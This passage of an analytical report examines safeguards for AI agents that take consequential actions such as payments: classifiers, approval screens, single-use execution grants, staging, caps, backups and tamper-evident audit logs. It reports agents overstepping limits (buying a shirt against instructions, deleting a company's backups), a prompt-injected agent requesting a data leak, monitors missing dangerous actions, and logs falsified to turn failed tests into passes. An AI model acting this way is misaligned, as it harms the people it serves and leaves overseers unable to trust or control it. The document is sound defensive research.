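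Telling the agents the scope before the check helped even more. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action. Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were complete, but a real employee's instructions would often leave something out. Even so, telling the invoice agent which suppliers and accounts it may pay seems more worthwhile than buying a stronger checker.

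Anthropic's cases are actions that somebody recognised as wrong, and Ji and colleagues made every request ambiguous on purpose, so neither 17% nor 81% is a general miss rate. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. A company's own miss rate will depend heavily on how often its employees don't state the limits of a task.

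### When dangerous actions are rare

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost every action is harmless. Let r be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of blocks that are right is

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f].

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a classifier has the error rates from Anthropic's first results, m = 17% and f = 0.4%. In a million actions, 1,000 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 830 of them and misses 170. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless actions, or 3,996. Only 830 of its 4,826 blocks, about one in six, stop a dangerous action.

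| Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions blocked per million | Dangerous actions missed per million | Harmless actions blocked per million | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 2 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 483 |

If the true miss rate is anywhere from 9% to 30%, the "one in six" figure stays between 15% and 19%. But the number of dangerous actions that get through could be anywhere from 90 to 300, which makes a large difference to losses.

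Whether one in six is good enough depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If the invoice company, with its million actions a day, instead sent every block to an employee, its staff would receive about 4,800 requests a day, most of them for harmless actions. This would recreate approval fatigue, because staff would have good reason to start approving requests without reading them.

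At the same base rate, the first stage alone would block about 84,900 harmless actions per million and miss 66 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 80,900 of those false alarms but misses 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms avoided. If each false alarm takes $2 of an employee's time, the company saves about $1,560 for each extra miss. That saving is worthwhile if the missed action deletes a branch of code that someone can restore, but not if it makes a $40,000 payment. The exact ratio is uncertain because the difference between the two miss rates comes from only about five of the 52 cases. Still, a company should probably use a stricter setting for its most consequential actions than for the rest.

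Checking only irreversible actions should also make a larger share of the blocks correct. Suppose all 1,000 dangerous actions were among the company's 8,000 irreversible ones. At the published rates, the classifier would block 830 dangerous actions and 28 harmless ones. However, the 0.4% false alarm rate comes from ordinary coding work, and harmless payments or deletions look more like dangerous actions than file searches do. Among the actions that reached the classifier in Ji and colleagues' test, the false alarm rate was 31.9%. At that rate, the classifier would block about 2,230 harmless actions, and about one block in four would be correct.

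### Better approval screens

People judge approval requests better when the screen shows the relevant history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading planted instructions, the agent asks to send the auditor a report containing the raw invoice rows, and a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

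Hossain and colleagues randomly or otherwise assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them dangerous.

| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
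| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). For violations that depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the screen stated the combined effect. The statement also has to be correct, and when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that traces where data came from, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

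A clearer screen can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test with the standard screen, one participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

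Warnings work better when they interrupt people and the problem is easy to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Participants noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time with a fixed notice, 20.0% with a persistent reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them. The alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, where the answer was easy to verify, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign that the system was well protected.

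Reviewers can also work hard but check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, an employee could read a forged invoice three times and miss the forgery, because only a call to the supplier would reveal it.

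Showing people fewer approval prompts may not help much on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and sent people the other ten. This group approved 46.1% of the same seven overreaching actions, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

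A third group set rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller may be happy with $12 of insurance they didn't request. But in the group asked to approve each action, 35% let the agent read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

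### Rare, well-prepared decisions

The results from coding prompts may be too pessimistic for the invoice company, which would ask people about payments to new accounts rather than routine commands. Claude Code users seem to think harder about larger questions. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many users may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because it was dangerous, but the difference shows that they don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

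Users also seem to prefer being asked for confirmation at a few well-chosen points. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants supervised agents that asked for confirmation either at selected points or only at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the selected points, and 81% of participants preferred them. However, the points were chosen to save time, so the study doesn't show whether they would help people catch dangerous actions more often.

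Limiting the number of decisions per person may be the hardest condition to meet. If 17 employees approved the company's 8,000 daily irreversible actions at one minute each, each employee would handle about 470 a day, far more than the 50 prompts after which the testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. If the company required approval only for 40 large payments to new accounts each day, two employees could spend ten minutes on each payment, enough time to phone the supplier on a number already on file, and still have more than half the day free.

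None of these experiments tested people on dangers as rare as those in real work. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were dangerous, and even with the best screen the volunteers refused 14% of the harmless ones. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all requests, so the volunteers were probably much more suspicious than people at work. As dangerous requests become rarer, reviewers have less reason to expect one, so a miss rate of 24% in the study could be much higher in an accounts department. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

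If the company measures its reviewers by planting errors, it needs to do so infrequently. If it planted a forged payment request every day, employees would learn to expect them and would catch a larger share of the forgeries than of real fraud. At one a week, it would take more than a year to get the 60 refusals in a row needed to show that their miss rate is below about 5%.

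## Tying approval to execution and limiting the damage

When an employee phones a supplier and then approves a $40,000 payment, the approval covers only that payment as it stood at that moment. The company's software may not send the request to the bank until an hour later. By then someone may have edited the supplier's bank details, the agent may have added a second invoice to the amount, or another agent may have already paid the bill. The employee's care doesn't help if the payment that runs differs from the one they saw on the screen.

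The approval screen can also misdescribe the action from the start, as it did by design in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. In real use, a software fault or an attacker could make the screen show a harmless description of a dangerous command.

### One payment through an execution grant

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the security company Havenlon, proposes that each approval should lead to a single-use permission for one exact action. Its worked example is a transfer of digital currency, but the steps would be the same if the invoice company were paying a supplier in dollars.

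An employee authorises a payment of up to $10,000 to an approved supplier, and the authorisation lasts 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The agent turns this into a proposal to pay $7,500 to that supplier's account, with a fee of at most $25. The proposal can't leave any detail to be settled later. Software then calculates the proposal's hash, a short code that changes if any detail changes.

A checking program compares the proposal with two sets of rules 100 seconds after the authorisation begins. The company's basic rules allow up to $10,000 and require proof that the supplier is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money. Its day-to-day rules can only add restrictions, and here they lower the limit to $9,000 and require approval from a set number of people. The program refuses the payment if any proof is missing, expired, uncertain or contradicted by other evidence.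 Otherwise, the company's software records the decision and issues the grant as a separate step.

The executor is the program that can actually send the payment. It repeats the checks just before paying.

| What the grant fixes | When the executor refuses |
|---|---|
| Supplier, account, amount and maximum fee | Any of these has changed |
| The versions of both sets of rules | The company has changed either set |
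| The evidence, including the approvals | Any item has changed or expired |
| The account's status and balance | Either has changed since the check |
| A period of validity | The period has ended |
| One use | Someone has already used or revoked the grant |

The grant can't outlast the employee's authorisation, so it expires within 900 seconds of the check, or sooner if any of the evidence does.

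The executor must check the grant, mark it as used and make the payment as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the same request could both pass the check before either marked the grant as used. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous requests using the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. But these trials used a simulated payment and a record held in one program's memory. A company can't update its own records and a bank's in one indivisible step, and if the connection drops, the company may not know whether the bank has paid.

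Fixing the balance also makes the design awkward for routine payments. If the company issued 50 grants at noon for an evening payment run from one account, the first payment would change the balance and void the other 49. The company would have to check and pay the bills one at a time.

A valid grant can still authorise a bad payment. Suppose a forged email leads the agent to change the supplier's bank details, and two employees approve the payment without phoning the supplier. Every check passes, and the grant restricts the payment to the thief's account. Wu and colleagues state that their design does not establish that the evidence is true, that the authorisation reflects what the employee wanted, or that the agent has no other way to pay.

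### Facts certified by outside systems

Better evidence would make such a grant harder to obtain. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes institutional attestation, in which independent systems of record certify the facts that a high-risk action depends on. The idea comes from how institutions regulate professionals. A doctor prescribing a controlled drug needs a valid licence, a verified patient record and a check for drug interactions, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

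Before deploying software, an agent sends a request to a central hub, which gives the request a random identification number. The agent sends this number to the company's testing system, code-review system and security scanner. Each returns a digitally signed message containing the number, its findings and an expiry time. The agent can't forge these messages because it doesn't have the signing keys. The hub checks that all three messages are present, genuine, current and for this request. It then applies a fixed rule, which requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two people approved the change, and no review comments or serious vulnerabilities remain.

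In the published example, the testing system's message doesn't identify the version of the software it tested. Unless the hub ties the identification number to one version, an agent could get one version tested and then deploy another. Wu and colleagues' outline for deployments avoids this by fixing the hash of the software package.

The invoice company could require its purchasing system to certify that it ordered the goods, its warehouse to certify that they arrived, and the receiving bank to certify that the account belongs to the supplier. Only the bank's certificate can expose forged bank details, because the goods were really ordered and delivered. The three certificates therefore provide only one layer of protection against this fraud.

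The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. A certificate from the company's own supplier database would not help here if the agent had just written the false account number into that database. A fact can also change after the issuer certifies it. If a relevant entry in a licence database changes about once a month, the chance of a change while a certificate is valid is about 1 in 8,600 for a certificate that lasts five minutes and about 1 in 30 for one that lasts a day.

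Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept but reports no experiments. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that collecting certificates takes time and engineering work, which is easier to justify for a few dozen large payments than for thousands of small ones.

### Signed payment mandates

Purchases from outside merchants are harder to control because no single company sees the whole transaction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The retailer never receives the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that provides the agent.

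Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to carry the user's limits along with the payment. The limits are in mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. When the user won't be present to approve the purchase, both start as open mandates containing limits. The agent then creates closed mandates for a specific purchase.

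Suppose an employee signs open mandates that let an agent buy office supplies from three merchants until Friday, spending up to $500 per payment and $2,000 in total. The agent chooses $380 worth of paper, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the goods and the price. The agent then signs closed mandates that include a hash of this checkout. If someone later raises the price to $480, the checkout no longer matches the hash, even though $480 is within the $500 limit.

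The limit on total spending is harder to enforce than the limit on each payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include a budget, but whoever checks the sixth payment of $400 must know about the other five. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, a small vendor's product for checking these mandates, records budget limits but does not yet enforce them. If each of the three merchants' payment processors enforced the $2,000 budget using only its own records, the agent could spend $6,000.

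AP2 also forbids an agent from creating overlapping mandates unless it has received an error receipt for the earlier attempt, so that it doesn't pay twice. This rule relies on the agent to follow it, whereas Wu and colleagues' executor refuses a second use whatever the agent does.

A mandate can settle who is responsible for a mistake without preventing it. In an example from Google Cloud, a user wants teal shoes, but the agent shows blue ones and the user approves them. The user is responsible because the signed record proves that they saw and approved the blue shoes. This protects an honest merchant but leaves the user with the wrong shoes.

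AP2 is still at an early stage. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added payments made without the user present, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, which said its payments working group would review and develop it. In July, *AP2*, a tracker by the software vendor Lumar, rated adoption as "early pilots". AP2 is an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for purchases by agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that AP2 is active only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support it. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 26 sites had adopted UCP by September.

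Use may grow quickly. On 17 November, Newsroom America reported that Google was rolling out a mode that lets its Gemini assistant complete purchases under spending caps, and filed the story under AP2. But PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. For now, a company that pays many suppliers will probably have to rely on its own checks and its bank's limits.

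### Previews and staged changes

Approvals and certificates will sometimes be wrong, so a company also needs ways to limit the damage from a wrong action. One is a dry run, which shows what an action would do without doing it. Before the invoice agent edits a line in a payment settings file, a dry run might show that the edit would put 200 invoices on new terms. But the live system can change between the dry run and the real action. For infrastructure changes, Wu and colleagues therefore suggest fixing both the exact plan and the system state it starts from.

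Staging goes further, because the agent works on a private copy and the company makes that same copy live if it passes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into the private copy, which it can read as if they were already live. Its messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results influenced each later step, as some path policies do. At the end, it checks everything together, then either makes the files live and releases the outbox, or discards both.

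Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that each led to a harmful action. In one, a routine-looking helper program added a line to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Checking the command would reveal only the program's name, but Cordon detected the change by running the program in the private copy.

| Protection | Stopped in time | Detected too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
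| Versions of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks and built the versions of existing defences that Cordon was compared with, so the comparison probably favours Cordon. The 45 tasks also cover only five types of risk. If the tasks were independent, 45 successes would put Cordon's miss rate below about 6%, but five independent successes, one for each type of risk, would only put it below 45%.

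Cordon didn't seem to prevent useful work. The agent completed 90.0% of tasks on a customer-service benchmark with it and 87.5% without it, and completed every task in a command-line set both ways. These scores don't show how often a person would have to approve harmless actions. On the 45 risky tasks, approving every flagged action increased the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, and rejecting them all reduced it to 23.6 seconds because the tasks ended earlier.

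Discarding a private copy is also more reliable than repairing the original. Chen and colleagues let an agent take a wrong step in five scripted tasks, then tried to undo it and continue. They ran each task three times and compared Cordon with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code.

| Method | Median time to undo | Median number of leftover differences | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
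| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Restoring files with Git left new, untracked files behind. Deleting those too fixed most tasks, but not the one in which the agent had changed a file's permissions.

### Holding back irreversible steps

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles each action according to whether it can be undone. When the system books a holiday, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, since it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email until the rest of the transaction is ready. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

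Before releasing anything irreversible, Atomix waits for earlier work on the same records to finish. It abandons the transaction if data that the agent relied on has since changed. This closes part of the gap between approving and acting, at least for data that passes through Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with four agents trying to cancel or modify the same order. Without protection, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Locking the order during each tool call hardly helped, because another agent could still change the order between the first agent's reading it and acting on it. With Atomix, there were no conflicts in 100 runs.

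In another test, something went wrong that should have stopped an email from going out, such as a tool failure or a timeout.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

The 500 trials covered five types of failure, with 100 trials of each. For four of the five types, undoing completed steps let the email out in every trial, so the repeats add little information and the test is closer to five observations than 500. It is still good evidence for holding emails back. Two older transaction methods also sent no emails wrongly, but needed more custom code for each tool.

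The last row matters most to a deployer because Atomix depends on someone correctly classifying each tool as reversible or irreversible, and many tools are unlabeled or mislabeled. The safest default would be to hold back any tool that nobody has reviewed.

Atomix had a smaller advantage in a test of fault recovery. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a simulated shop, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and a method that returned to a checkpoint completed 16. The other methods completed at most 7% of tasks. Checkpoints are therefore a reasonable way to recover a task, although they are poorly suited to preventing an email from being sent.

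Holding actions back doesn't work if the agent needs the result to continue. The invoice agent can't read a supplier's answer to an email that is still in the outbox. The company would have to split the task into two transactions, with the email sent at the end of the first, and could no longer take the email back if the second failed. It is also possible for one irreversible action in a transaction to succeed and another to fail. If Atomix releases a payment and the mail server then fails, the supplier gets the money without the notice. Atomix can only retry and record what happened. The last action should therefore be the one whose failure would cause less harm.

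### Delays and spending caps

Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a payment instruction, unlike a wrong trading signal, moves money by itself. A delay before settlement gives people time to cancel a wrong instruction.

The delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the error during it. A supplier whose payment went to a thief might not complain for weeks. The company could instead contact the supplier at the address already on file as soon as anyone changes the bank details. Suppose warnings like this expose a forgery after 12 hours on average, with the chance of discovery constant over time. The share caught during a delay of D hours is

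1 − e^(−D/12).

A short delay may achieve very little. In an invented example, a one-hour delay would catch 8% of forgeries, a 24-hour delay 86% and a 48-hour delay 98%. The company should also issue the execution grant only after the payment delay ends, since a grant that lasts 15 minutes would expire during the wait.

Spending caps limit the damage even if nobody notices a problem. A cap on the task would have stopped the accounting agent's $50,000 loop early, but a company also needs caps on larger totals. If the invoice company's agents perform 8,000 tasks a day and can spend $500 on each, a fault that affects every task could cost $4 million in a day. The company could add daily caps for each payee and for all agents together. Staff would sometimes have to raise these caps for legitimate work, but the agents must not be able to raise them.

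A cap on the rate of spending gives people more time to respond. The Binance theft lasted nearly four hours, so a limit of $200 million an hour would have kept the loss below $800 million, provided the thieves could not change the limit. But the limit could also have blocked customers on a busy day.

When an agent reaches a cap, the company should block its new requests, empty its outbox and revoke its unused grants. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when someone revokes a grant just as the executor tries to use it. In all 100 trials, either the revocation or the payment clearly won, and no payment followed a successful revocation. But if the payment wins, revoking the grant doesn't bring the money back.

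### Backups and what they can't restore

Backups protect data only if the agent can't delete them too. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the data. Backups should be in a separate account, and no credential that the agent could find should allow it to delete them. A company should assume that an agent may find any credential on the systems it can read.

The more often the company backs up its data, the less it loses. A deletion at a random time destroys an average of 12 hours of changes if backups are nightly, but only 30 minutes if they are hourly. The company must also keep old copies for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed. If an agent corrupts a supplier's record, nobody notices for 40 days, and the company keeps backups for only 30 days, every remaining copy will contain the error.

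Restoring a backup can cause new errors because it doesn't reverse anything that happened outside the company. Suppose the invoice company restores last night's ledger after its agents have paid 200 bills this morning. The restored ledger shows those bills as unpaid, so the agents may pay them again. The company should compare the ledger with its bank records before restarting the agents. It can also attach a unique code to each payment request, so that banks that support such codes can recognise and ignore repeated requests. Cordon and Atomix both use such codes.

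Restoring a backup doesn't retrieve a sent email or a leaked file. The company can change a leaked password, but it can't undo the disclosure of a price list to a competitor. If agents send links to files instead of attaching them, staff who notice a mistake in time can withdraw access before the recipient opens the link.

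## Auditing what agents did

Staff can recall a payment or withdraw access to a file only once they know something went wrong. An audit examines past actions to establish what an agent did and who or what allowed it. Auditing detects failures and deters people from causing or hiding them, but it does not prevent the action under review. If the invoice company's auditor discovers a forged account number on Tuesday, the $40,000 that an agent sent there on Monday may already be gone. The company can still stop the next payment to that account and find out which check failed.

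### What the record must hold

The audit trail has to let an outsider reconstruct an action without relying on anyone's memory. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each entry. Grouped into six parts and applied to a $40,000 payment, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
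|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity and version | The agent's name, model, instructions and tool versions | Whether other agents have the same fault |
| Request | An employee's instruction to settle this week's bills, and any delegation between agents | Whether the payment was part of the task |
| Prior steps | The email with new bank details, and the edit to the supplier's record | Where the account number came from |
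| Exact parameters | The amount and account, as proposed and as sent | Whether the payment changed on the way |
| Authority | The payment rule's version and result; the approver, the time and the screen they saw | Who or what allowed it |
| Resulting state | The bank's confirmation and the new balance | Whether the payment went through |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting an agent standard that lists minimum audit fields. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the list includes the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the invoice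 agent had permission to send an email, but not that it sent the price list to the wrong supplier.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy problems and may be covered by contracts that forbid logging it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025) want investigators to have it because it can help explain how a prompt injection succeeded. The reasoning seems worth keeping as a source of leads, in a separate store with tighter access. The account number and the approval matter more as evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced the action.

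For agents that save notes between tasks, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends recording changes to the agent's memory in a way that reveals tampering. Otherwise, an auditor may read the current notes without knowing what they contained when the agent acted.

### Decisions an auditor can repeat

An auditor also needs to check that the company's rules allowed the payment. This is possible if the rule check is deterministic, which *Faramesh* (2026) defines as always giving the same result for the same action, rules and system state. The log must therefore preserve all three as they were at the time of the payment. If the company lowered its payment limit from $9,000 to $8,000 in April, an auditor who checked a March payment of $8,500 against the new limit would wrongly report a violation.

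Under Salfeld-Nebgen's system of certified facts, an outsider can repeat a decision by checking the certificates' signatures, confirming that the certificates belong to that request, and running the rule again. A language model's decision is harder to repeat. Claude Code's permission checker can judge the same action differently between runs, so a different answer during an audit would not show that anyone had altered the log. When a model makes the decision, the company can only preserve the verdict, the model's version and the model's input.

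*Brain API* (2026) compares its own detailed decision records with an ordinary log of requests allowed or refused. The detailed records contained answers to all six of an auditor's questions, and the ordinary log contained answers to two. The choice of questions accounts for part of this gap, since two were about alternative actions, which an ordinary system never considers. In a second test, the researchers recomputed the chosen action from the record alone and got the right one in all 10 cases. That test assumed the recorded results of the policy checks were correct, so it would not have exposed a false one.

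### How chained hashes reveal changes

Someone who approved a fraudulent payment might later edit the log to hide it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry stores a hash calculated from its own contents, its number in the sequence and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 500 from $40,000 to $4,000, its contents no longer match h₅₀₀. If they recalculate h₅₀₀ as well, it no longer matches the value that went into h₅₀₁. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash.

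Someone with full control of a hash-chained log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will be consistent. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash at regular intervals to a place the company can't alter, such as an outside auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. Anyone can then compare the log with the hash sent earlier. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company runs the log, others still have to trust the company, even if nobody can edit the log.

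Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Storing a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries made these changes detectable. The chain also couldn't reveal a fork, in which the company keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows different ones to different people. Only comparison with a hash held outside the company revealed the forks, in all ten trials. These results follow from how hashes work, so the test mainly confirms that the software was built correctly.

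### Why the agent's own record is not enough

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed a log entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. An agent's closing message is even weaker evidence, because it may report a bill as paid when the payment failed.

The detailed log usually comes from the agent's framework. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then added a hash chain to one framework and made that framework write false records in 28 runs. Half the runs left out a reply from the model and the other half included an invented sentence, but the chain verified every time.

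Records can also be wrong even when no one has falsified them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several in one reply, the framework rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason occurred in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, and nothing in the records showed that anything was missing.

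Dai and colleagues add a second record, which the framework can't write to. It logs everything that passes between the framework and the model, as well as every program started and every file changed. Software then compares the two records. An item that appears only in the second record was omitted from the framework's record, and one that appears only in the framework's record was invented or altered.

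| Method | Altered records detected | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reading the record | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro reading the record | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the record | 85% | 42% |
| Panels of three people reading the record | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with a second record | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The test was hard for the readers because Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell which of two copies was altered. The last row also comes from a different set of runs. The comparison was tested on so few alterations that its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. On an earlier set of records, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered ones until the researchers added more exceptions for text that frameworks legitimately write themselves. Even so, the gap is large, because a reader with only one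 account of events has nothing to compare it with.

A record of messages to and from the model can contain false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had the framework change any failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the false results entered both records. Eleven of the runs had a failed result to change, and the log of programs revealed the change in all 11 because it held the test program's own exit code. For the invoice company, the bank's statement and the mail server's delivery log could provide the same check. Each records what happened outside the agent, and the team that runs the agents shouldn't be able to edit either.

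### Testing a claim against the records

Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor can't test this until the firm specifies the period, the exact rule, the records needed to check it and who writes them. The firm therefore claims only that, before the agent sent any external email with an attachment in March, a person had approved that recipient and that attachment. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway that delivers the emails.

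For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the gateway shows the delivery. But the approval server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval, so this one email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the approval server's log for the relevant hour. The correct finding is "undecidable", because the lost log may have contained an approval. In a third case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain is intact, so only the gateway's record reveals the gap.

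Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its AI agent sent in March. Proving this is much harder than disproving it. The firm would have to match every delivered email to an approval and show that no email could have left by another route. Even then, the records would not show whether the approvers understood what they were approving.

### Reading logs with people and language models

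Software can compare account numbers, but it can't easily tell whether an agent misread an employee's instruction. Checking for such a mistake takes log analysis, in which people or language models read the agent's inputs, steps and outputs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out a four-step method. The method is meant for benchmark results, but most of it also suits live work.

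The analyst first decides what the analysis is for, then confirms that the logs contain the necessary information. The third step is to write a rubric, a set of precise conditions for labelling a log, and test its labels against people's judgements on logs not used to write it. "Did the agent change a supplier's bank details based only on an email?" is a much better rubric question than "Did the agent do anything dangerous?", which is too vague. The last step is to measure how the labels relate to outcomes, such as whether the behaviour is more common in failed tasks.

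Kirgis and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks from the simulated airline's customer-service test. They asked two language models which tasks were faulty, for instance because the answer key broke the airline's policy. Their own review found 25 faulty tasks. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same tasks.

| Reviewer | Faulty tasks missed, of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, of 25 | Flags that were right |
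|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 73% |
| Amazon's team | 5 | 4 | 83% |

The models missed less than the human team but raised two to three times as many false alarms. The comparison may also overstate the models' accuracy, because Kirgis and colleagues made their own judgements after seeing an initial set of the models' labels. These error rates are only a rough guide to what a company should expect, because finding a faulty test question differs from finding a dangerous payment.

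For rare events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the analysis to miss as few as possible, since people can easily check the few cases it flags. This works only if the false alarm rate is very low. Suppose 8 of the invoice company's 8,000 daily irreversible actions are failures. A model with Sonnet 4.5's error rates would catch seven or eight of them, but it would also flag about 2,880 harmless actions. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 80 harmless actions, which two people could check in a day.

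Well-organised logs reduce the work of auditing. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the safety check that had evaluated an action returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the relevant field returned only the correct match. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the searches themselves, but the result is believable because a common word can appear many times in a long log.

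### Choosing which actions to review

The company can't have people read a million actions a day, so it has to take a sample. Suppose its reviewers have time for 1,000, and the day's only failures are the 8 among the 8,000 irreversible actions. If they draw n actions at random from a group of N that contains all 8 failures, each failure has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping, and the chance of finding at least one is approximately

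1 − (1 − n/N)⁸.

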